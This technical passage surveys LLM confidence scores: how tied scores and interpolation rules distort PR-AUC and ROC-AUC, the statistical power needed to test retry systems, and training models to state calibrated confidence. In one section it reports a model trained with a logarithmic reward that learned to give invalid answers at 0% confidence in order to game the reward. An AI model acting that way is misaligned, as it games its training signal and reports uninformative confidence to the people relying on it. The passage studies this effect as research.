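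The straight line implies results that no operator could get. At a recall of 0.5 on MNLI, it gives a precision of 0.83, but picking half of the tied cases at random would give 0.66. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the straight-line method "can be too optimistic". The function uses steps instead, following the average precision formula from the 200-task example. Under this formula, a constant score gets 1 × π, or 0 after normalisation.

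A third method computes the precision expected if the tied cases were put in random order. All three can be applied to the 200-task example, with wrong answers as the positive class:

| Score | Steps | Random order within ties | Straight lines from precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| Verbalised | 0.182 | 0.209 | 0.294 |
| Vote share | 0.261 | 0.289 | 0.427 |

Linear interpolation ranks the constant score first by a wide margin. The other two methods produce the same order as each other. Step interpolation is slightly pessimistic because it assigns a whole tied group the precision at its far end.

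Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines also favours coarse scores over fine ones. Sun and colleagues report that a learned combination of ten paraphrased prompts had a higher PR-AUC than a single stated confidence in only 9 of the 25 pairs, but it was behind by 0.015 or less in 13 of the other 16. If a score's top group contains 80% of the positives and is 97% positive, the first straight line alone adds 0.012 to its PR-AUC. A step-wise calculation could therefore reverse many of these 16 results, though not the one with the largest gap, which was for Llama 3.1 8B on PubMedQA.

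Asking the model for more digits didn't solve the problem of few thresholds. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, PR-AUC fell in all six pairs they tried. For GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is below the positive rate, so losing the straight-line bonus can't fully explain the drop. Adding random noise to the stated scores also creates new thresholds, but in 17 of 18 pairs it didn't change the share of answers that could be accepted within a risk limit. Combining the answers to ten sub-questions raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 but didn't reliably improve the trade-off between coverage and risk. The plain stated score had the better trade-off in 12 pairs and the combined score in 10.

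The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of score. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same predictions from a classifier of blood cells and got six different PR-AUCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier only answered yes or no, so the curve had few points and the PR-AUC depended almost entirely on how each tool joined them. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the thirteen teams came first under three of the calculations and last under seven. Most of the tools gave identical ROC-AUCs. Chen and colleagues advise against joining the points with straight lines and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method.

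### Ties in ROC-AUC and at a cutoff

A ROC curve should cross a group of tied scores in a straight line, because choosing at random within the group adds true and false positives in fixed proportion. This is equivalent to counting each tied pair as half when computing the area under the curve. Some programs still handle ties incorrectly. When Sethi corrected the treatment of ties on 50 arithmetic problems, the ROC-AUC of agreement among four samples rose from 0.870 to 0.919, and with eight samples, where ties are rarer, from 0.926 to 0.945.

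A cutoff that falls inside a tied group causes a related error. On the same problems, keeping the 30 answers with the most agreement gave an accuracy of 100%. But eight answers were tied for the last places, and the program filled those places in the order the answers were stored. Across all possible orders, accuracy averaged 99.17% and ranged from 96.7% to 100%. Those figures imply that a random order would have given an accuracy below 100% one time in four.

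The cost of ties can also be measured. *B-CARE* (2026), a study of errors in classifying the stance of a text, compares a score with seven possible values against one with about 790 distinct values on 800 cases. It isolates the part of the difference in ROC-AUC that comes from pairs the coarse score leaves tied. Rearranged, the formula gives the gain from using a second score only to break ties:

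gain = share of pairs tied × (second score's ROC-AUC on those pairs − ½)

In the 200-task example, verbalised confidence ties 53% of the pairs. If a second score were used to break these ties and ordered 70% of the tied pairs correctly, ROC-AUC would rise from 0.627 to 0.733, a gain of 0.53 × 0.20, or about 0.11. The order of the other pairs would not change.

### From first place to last

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that changing only the interpolation rule could move vote share from the best score to the worst. They tested Qwen3-32B on four datasets: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topics of questions and one on how well products match a search.

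On SST-2, one of the film-review sets, the model output only eight different confidence values over 872 reviews, and more than half were exactly 95%. An operator could reject 23.6% of the answers and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% meant moving to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. Neither switching to a scale from 0 to 9 nor turning on the model's reasoning helped.

Their main metric was the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The analyst rejects the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. By convention, accuracy is 1 when every answer has been rejected. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

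| Score | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Average stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Most of the problem comes from the convention for the end of the curve. Four samples with few possible labels often agree, so even the strictest threshold on the vote share accepts a large group of unanimous answers. The convention then adds a straight line from that group's accuracy up to an accuracy of 1, which cannot be reached at any threshold. A random score had an area of 0.652, which suggests that the model was right on roughly 65% of the questions. If points are joined with straight lines, a constant score would then have an area of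 (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2, or about 0.83, higher than those of all five methods in the table.

Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps. Splitting a tied group at random leaves its accuracy unchanged on average, so the real curve is flat past the last threshold, as it is under the step rule. Vote share also ranks last by ROC-AUC, which handles ties properly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities weren't available, vote share fell from first to last of four scores.

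The result is specific to four samples and tasks with two to ten labels, where runs can easily agree by chance. It doesn't contradict earlier experiments where votes separated right from wrong answers to arithmetic problems, because those experiments used ROC-AUC and the answers could be any number.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to get more thresholds from a single stated confidence, by replacing each digit the model writes with the average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The score is then 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5%, where the model would probably have written 95%. This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

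The method produced at least 630 distinct values on each dataset. On SST-2, an operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. It improved the ranking much less, with ROC-AUC rising from 0.661 to 0.670. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

### Judges that are nearly always highly confident

Confidence ratings given in words can be even coarser than numeric ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs of agents that operate smartphone apps, which people labelled as successes (53%) or failures. LLM judges then read the record of each run and gave a verdict. In one of the judging methods, the model also rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Each of the five underlying models rated 95% to 100% of its verdicts as high confidence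 and none as low, so the rating was useless for setting a threshold.

Counting votes worked much better. Wang and colleagues had six judging methods, which differed in their prompts and in whether they saw all the screenshots, only the last one, or mostly text. The number of methods that voted "success" can be anything from 0 to 6. As a score, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the model, and a PR-AUC of 0.88 to 0.94, compared with 0.53 for a random score. These are the results with GPT-5 mini:

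| Votes needed to accept a run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% |

Each extra vote means fewer failures are accepted but more successes are rejected. Wang and colleagues suggest three votes for measuring an agent's performance and five for choosing runs to reward in training, where accepting a failure reinforces the wrong behaviour.

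The votes came from six different methods rather than repeats of the same prompt, so this isn't a test of ordinary vote share. Together, the six methods used about 59,000 tokens per run. The simplest one used 3,500 and had a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 95.1% on its own. At a threshold of three votes, the extra methods added very little, and their main benefit was the choice of stricter thresholds.

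The trade-off would be harder to see with an agent that succeeds nine times in ten. If the judges accepted the same fractions of successes and failures as before, precision would be 98.6% with a three-vote rule and 99.4% with a five-vote rule. But the share of rejected runs that were real failures would be 59% with three votes and only 25% with five.

### A near-perfect ranking that changed no outcome

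The coarse scores above had many errors to detect, but Sethi shows what can happen when a confidence score triggers a retry and there are few errors to correct.

In the first experiment, the one with reworded prompts, agreement had a ROC-AUC of 0.990 but no outcome changed. The small model Qwen2.5-3B attempted 30 tasks in a simulated house, and the system replaced an action with a new sample if fewer than half of the replies to three rewordings matched it. The 11 successes and 19 failures form only 209 pairs of one success and one failure, so about two pairs were in the wrong order. In a larger test with three attempts at each task, the system and a single run without checks succeeded on the same 33 of 90 attempts. Sethi didn't record how often the system replaced an action in this test, so it isn't clear whether the replacements failed or were rare.

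Sethi breaks down the change in accuracy, which is the share of answers corrected (recoveries) minus the share spoiled (harms), as follows:

change in accuracy = g × (e × r − (1 − e) × h)

Here g is the fraction of answers the system replaces, e is the fraction of replaced answers that were wrong, r is the chance that replacing a wrong answer gives a right one, and h is the chance that replacing a right answer gives a wrong one. ROC-AUC gives some information about e but none about r or h.

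In the 200-task example, suppose the operator retries the 20 answers with a 3/5 vote, 8 of which are wrong. If retries correct half of the wrong answers and spoil one in six of the right ones, there are four recoveries and two harms:

0.10 × (0.40 × 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.167) = 0.01

Accuracy rises by one percentage point, or two tasks in 200. Ten retries gain one correct answer on average, so retrying is worthwhile only if ten retries cost less than a correct answer is worth. If retries made a third of the right answers wrong, the gain would be zero.

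### Six changes needed, four errors available

To test whether a retry system helps, an analyst runs it and the plain agent on the same tasks, then counts the tasks whose outcomes differ. Tasks that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If the system made no real difference, each changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When all d changes are improvements, the two-sided p-value is

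p = 2 × (½)^d

Five improvements give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so at least six are needed to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

A retry can only improve a wrong answer, so the number of initial errors limits the number of improvements. In Sethi's second experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 60 school-level arithmetic problems and got four wrong. Even a system that corrected all four and introduced no new errors would have had a p-value of 0.125, so the test could not have given a significant result in its favour. Harms would add more changed outcomes, but they count against the system. Four recoveries and two harms, as in the 200-task example, give a p-value of 0.69.

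Sethi points out that anyone could have known this before paying for the runs, by comparing the number of errors with the number of changes the test needs. The requirement grows quickly as agents improve. The last column of this table uses Sethi's calculations of how many tasks give an 80% chance of a significant result, on the assumption that the system corrects half of the errors and spoils nothing:

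| Initial error rate | Largest possible gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 157 |
| 4% | 4 points | 400 |
| 2% | 2 points | 800 |

The second experiment also shows why the number of replacements should be reported. Three of the systems tested could replace an answer when agreement was low, but none of them did so on the arithmetic problems. Five of the six systems still did better than the plain agent, each by the same one task. That was the only task on which identical requests at temperature 0 had returned different answers, so the gain came from randomness in the service. On 60 house tasks, a system that drew two to four samples and voted gained four tasks, more than any system that checked for agreement with reworded prompts.

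Four errors are also too few to compare the confidence scores. Sethi applied five scores to the same 60 arithmetic answers and got ROC-AUCs from 0.625 to 0.821, but every interval extended to 0.5 or below. The vote-based scores were 1 on nearly every answer. Agreement with three extra samples was below 1 on only two answers, both wrong, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.75. With four errors, each error scored below all the correct answers, rather than tied with them, adds 0.125, so one answer can change which score ranks highest.

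### A procedure for high base rates

Most of these problems can be found before the main experiment, by running the plain agent once on the test tasks and counting its errors. For a comparison of rankings, about 110 errors were needed to narrow the interval in the 200-task example to ±0.05. For a comparison of two systems, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks required for an 80% chance of a significant difference. In terms of changed outcomes, the formula is

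tasks needed = 7.85 × (share of outcomes changed − net gain²) ÷ net gain²

If a system corrects 5% of the answers and spoils none, detecting the gain takes an estimated 149 tasks, close to Sethi's exact figure of 157. If it corrects 6% and spoils 1%, the net gain is the same, but detecting it takes 212 tasks. Kotawala divides the actual number of tasks by the number needed, and a ratio below 1 means the test is too small to detect a difference of that size. Of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard, 11 had ratios below 1. Sethi's 60 problems had a ratio of 0.38 for a five-point gain.

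When there are too few errors, the simplest remedy is to add harder tasks. Comparisons should report results on these tasks separately, because the confidence score may rank answers differently on them and the error rate across all tasks no longer describes the agent's normal work.

The alternative is to keep the agent's normal tasks but label more of the ones likely to contain errors. Each labelled task must then be weighted by the number of tasks it represents. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) presents a version for very rare classes that uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next.

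It is tempting to choose tasks with low vote shares, but this works badly if the aim is to measure the vote share itself. Suppose there are 2,000 unlabelled tasks with the same pattern as the 200-task example, and the budget allows 300 labels:

| Labels | Errors found | Unanimous errors found | Standard error of ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | about 30 | about 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 from each vote group | about 62 | about 5 | 0.058 |

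The second plan yields twice as many errors but measures ROC-AUC less precisely, because it yields only half as many unanimous errors, which lower the score's ROC-AUC most, and gives each a large weight. It is better to select tasks by something other than the score under test, such as user complaints, past failures on similar tasks, or disagreement with a different model.

A comparison should state its rule for handling ties, how many distinct values each score takes and what share of cases has the most common value. It should compute PR-AUC stepwise or average it over random orderings of the tied cases, and name the software. As a quick check, a constant score run through the same code should give a PR-AUC equal to the positive rate, a normalised PR-AUC of 0 and a ROC-AUC of 0.5. If a cutoff splits a tied group, the comparison should report the average result over random orderings, along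 with the best and worst results.

Every result also needs an interval, including a result of no difference. When Sethi's retry system changed no outcomes, the usual bootstrap gave an interval of zero width, because resampling tasks without changes can never produce one. The highest rate of change still compatible with seeing none in n tasks, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The house tasks had only 26 distinct set-ups, so up to 10.9% of outcomes could change in the long run. It also helps to decide in advance when a sample is too small to test. For example, the analysis software for *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for measuring fairness in language models, labels any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports an interval but no significance test.

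## Training a model to state a better confidence

A developer can train a model to state, after a single run, a confidence that replaces a score computed from many runs. Unlike recalibration, this changes the model itself. Most of the extra computation happens once, during training, and each later task needs only one run, whereas voting needs several.

Each training example needs a target. One option is the correctness label, which teaches the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The other is the model's vote share, which teaches it to state how often its answers agree when it is run several times on the same question. Vote share requires no ground truth.

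### Where the two targets differ

Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, giving 1931 nine times and 1937 once. These are the possible targets for the answer 1931:

| Target | Bridge opened in 1931 | Bridge opened in 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correctness label | 1 | 0 |

If the bridge opened in 1931, both targets train the model to state high confidence. If it opened in 1937, the vote share still trains the model to state 90%, while the correctness label trains it to state a low number. A model that learned its vote shares perfectly would therefore also learn to be confident in wrong answers that most of its votes agree on. In the 200-task example, 7 of the 20 errors had unanimous votes, and the model would give those 7 its highest confidence.

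*Position* notes that a model can't compute correctness labels itself, so they have to come from outside. Even with these labels, learning that 1931 is wrong helps with other questions only if the model can detect some difference between its consistent errors and the things it knows. If it can't, the best it can do on a new question is to state how often its equally consistent answers are right.

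### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to a question, and training makes the replies that earned more reward more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess at 100% confidence earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

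reward = Y − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Subtracting this from p, the expected value of Y, gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The model controls c, and the second term is smallest when c = p. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

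The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Even with the correctness term, some penalties still reward this strategy. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, an honest model with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative when p is below about 0.65, so on hard questions the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

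Damani and colleagues compared training with the logarithmic score and with the Brier score on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version did slightly worse than the Brier version but didn't learn to give invalid answers like this.

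### Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs so that some questions warranted low confidence. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated a confidence. The researchers trained a comparison model with the usual correctness reward. For a third method, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether the comparison model's answers were right.

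| Method | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | ROC-AUC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The first three columns show results on HotpotQA, and the "new tasks" are six other sets of questions on facts, science, mathematics and common sense. The model trained with the correctness reward had a ROC-AUC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence on almost every question. The Brier reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the new tasks.

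The gain in ranking on HotpotQA is less impressive than the gain in calibration. The comparison model's average probability for its answer tokens had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the trained confidence, though it fell to 0.60 on the new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 on the new tasks is still high.

In a second experiment, the model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy was again almost the same with either reward (72.7% and 72.9%), and the Brier reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But ROC-AUC with the Brier reward was only 0.67, against 0.78 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate version before reinforcement learning, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. This version matched the classifier's 0.78, but its accuracy on new tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning.

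The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the HotpotQA model did not write the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the comparison model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Teaching Gemma its own vote share

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried the other target on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and preregistered the plan and its decision rules. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli kept the 1,107 questions whose majority answer was correct and fine-tuned the model to write that answer and a confidence, which ranged from 5% if none of the ten samples were correct to 95% if all were. Because every majority answer in this set was correct, the target was in effect the share of samples that gave the majority answer.

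The trained model failed the preregistered test. On 1,000 held-out trivia questions, ROC-AUC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping the project after this result. The cause was in the training data. Gemma had answered 963 of the 1,107 questions correctly all ten times, so the target confidence was 95% for 87% of the questions, and the model could fit the targets well by always stating 95%.

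After seeing this result, Cacioli ran an unplanned variant that put back the 893 questions with a wrong majority answer. ROC-AUC on the held-out questions was 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers, but with the confidences shuffled between questions, scored 0.501, so learning the format can't explain the gain. The paper's paired estimate of the improvement is 0.168 (interval 0.132 to 0.203), which is smaller than the gap between 0.554 and 0.774. However, the 0.774 can be reproduced from the published counts.

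The restored questions also changed what the model learned. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its vote share was 100%, but the target confidence was 5% because no sample was correct. The variant that worked was therefore trained on correctness, although the paper describes it as distilling self-consistency. The paper compares the ROC-AUC of 0.774 with 0.999 for ten samples. The 0.999 score is also based on the number of correct samples, so it requires the ground truth, and an ordinary vote would do worse.

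The trained model stated either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every question. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Recalibration could correct those two values but couldn't add levels between them.

Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the variant and 7.6 in the preregistered test. Only the variant trained the model to write wrong answers, so that training can't be the main reason for the loss. On multiple-choice exam questions, which weren't in the training data, ROC-AUC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54% to 77%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much. The shorter answer format it learned may have helped, but this can't be checked against the control model because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable. The experiment used one model and one training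 run per condition, so the positive result needs a planned replication.

### What trained confidence responds to

Training on correctness labels should lower a model's confidence in its consistent errors, but this may work only on questions similar to those in training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model learned to predict the probability it would give to the correct option when answering without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used a small trained probe to read this prediction from the model's internal activations before it answered, rather than having the model state its confidence in words. They tested each model on topics it had not trained on.

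They then compared the prediction with accuracy and with the concentration of the model's answers:

concentration = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

Concentration is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one, so it resembles a vote share from unlimited runs. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its concentration is 0.88.

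When the test questions were close to the training data, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with concentration. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on several kinds of arithmetic and tested on multiplication by a one-digit number. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. On many of the medical questions, the model reliably chose a wrong option, so its accuracy was near zero, but it often predicted a high accuracy and never predicted one below 25%, the level of blind guessing.

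The same pattern held for most of the ten models. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following concentration when the questions were about science or medicine. Across all test questions, confidence came closer to concentration the further a question was from the nearest training questions.

The order of learning also fits this. Early in training, confidence followed concentration. After more training on science or medicine, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed concentration on held-out topics. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question rather than a general way to recognise their mistakes. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that both may produce the same internal signal.

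On unfamiliar topics, then, a model trained on correctness may report roughly its vote share and miss the same consistent errors as voting. An operator who wants to catch those errors should include training tasks very similar to the agent's real work. The result may not carry over fully to models that reason before stating a confidence, since reasoning can bring up alternatives that a direct answer doesn't. An operator can check this by calculating ROC-AUC only on questions with unanimous votes. A score that merely reproduces the vote share gets 0.5 there, and a higher value means the score contains information that voting lacks.

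### Giving the model more confidence values to try

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces a further difficulty with reinforcement learning to the confidence values a model tends to state before training. A reward can only reinforce values that the model states. In the three reasoning models the paper examined, fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 50%. Even at 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight replies would contain no such reply, so training would have no low value to reinforce on a question that deserved one.

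Their method, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 replies to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems and check every answer.
2. Give each reply a target halfway between the problem's success rate and the reply's own correctness label. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80 and the wrong ones get 0.30.
3. Select the same number of replies for every target value, so that the model sees low, middling and high confidences equally often.
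4. Fine-tune on the confidence in all of these replies, but on the reasoning and answer only in the right ones.

The targets in step 2 still average to the success rate, here 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. Step 3 avoids the problem that made Gemma's preregistered test fail, and step 4 avoids training the model to imitate wrong solutions.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of other, mostly factual questions. "Brier reward" is the method of Damani and colleagues.

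| Training | Accuracy, maths | ROC-AUC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, new tasks | ROC-AUC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Brier reward only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

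Wang and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning methods, and starting from CalibSFT improved average ROC-AUC and ECE on both groups of tasks for all of them. CalibSFT alone transferred poorly to the new tasks. It nearly halved ECE but made the confidence ranking worse than before training, which suggests that it mostly lowered the model's confidence on those tasks.

Even the combined method doesn't give usable probabilities on new tasks. Its Brier score there was 0.232, worse than the score of about 0.206 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each set of questions would get. In mathematics, the trained confidence clearly beat that baseline, scoring 0.128 against 0.193. An operator moving the model to a new kind of task would still need some labelled examples from that task to recalibrate it.

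Wang and colleagues also compared training targets by fine-tuning the same model on a shared set of replies. Their mixed target gave a ROC-AUC of 0.797 in mathematics, compared with 0.735 for the success rate alone and 0.577 for a target based on agreement between samples. The comparison was uneven, so it isn't strong evidence against training on vote shares. The agreement target used only right answers and half as many training steps, and it measured how similar the replies were in meaning instead of counting matching final answers. Gemma's preregistered test also left out questions with wrong majorities. Neither experiment shows how well a model can learn its vote share from a full range of examples.

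### What training costs compared with repeated runs

For CalibSFT, collecting the 1.85 million sampled replies took about 147 GPU-hours, fine-tuning took another 9, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning took 122. The total of 278 GPU-hours would be enough to sample roughly 3.5 million more replies at the same rate. An operator who replaces five runs per task with one saves four, so training would save as much compute as it used after about 870,000 tasks of similar length. If the operator were replacing two runs with one, this would take 3.5 million tasks. Sampling 10 replies per problem instead of 50 cuts collection to about 32 GPU-hours and lowers the total and both break-even points by around 40%.

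This estimate attributes the whole cost to the confidence score, although reinforcement learning also made the answers more accurate. It also excludes the cost of labelling. Programs could check the mathematics answers for almost nothing, but if a person has to judge an agent's work, most operators could not label tens of thousands of runs. Recalibration can work with dozens or hundreds of labelled runs. Training also requires access to the model's weights, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model. Multi-step agents can also be trained on final outcomes, but each example then requires a full run.

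Stating the trained confidence also takes extra tokens at the time of use. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, replies with the written analysis averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 from the model trained with the correctness reward. One reply with an analysis therefore used more tokens than two plain replies (about 184) but fewer than five (about 460). Without the analysis, replies from the model trained to state its confidence averaged 113 tokens.

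A single run also misses the accuracy gains that voting can provide. With the combined training, taking the majority answer from several replies (four for most benchmarks) raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.2% to 72.3% in mathematics and from 45.7% to 47.2% on the new tasks. Averaging the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer raised ROC-AUC by only about 0.01. For a well-trained model on mathematics problems like these, the main benefit of extra runs would be more correct answers.
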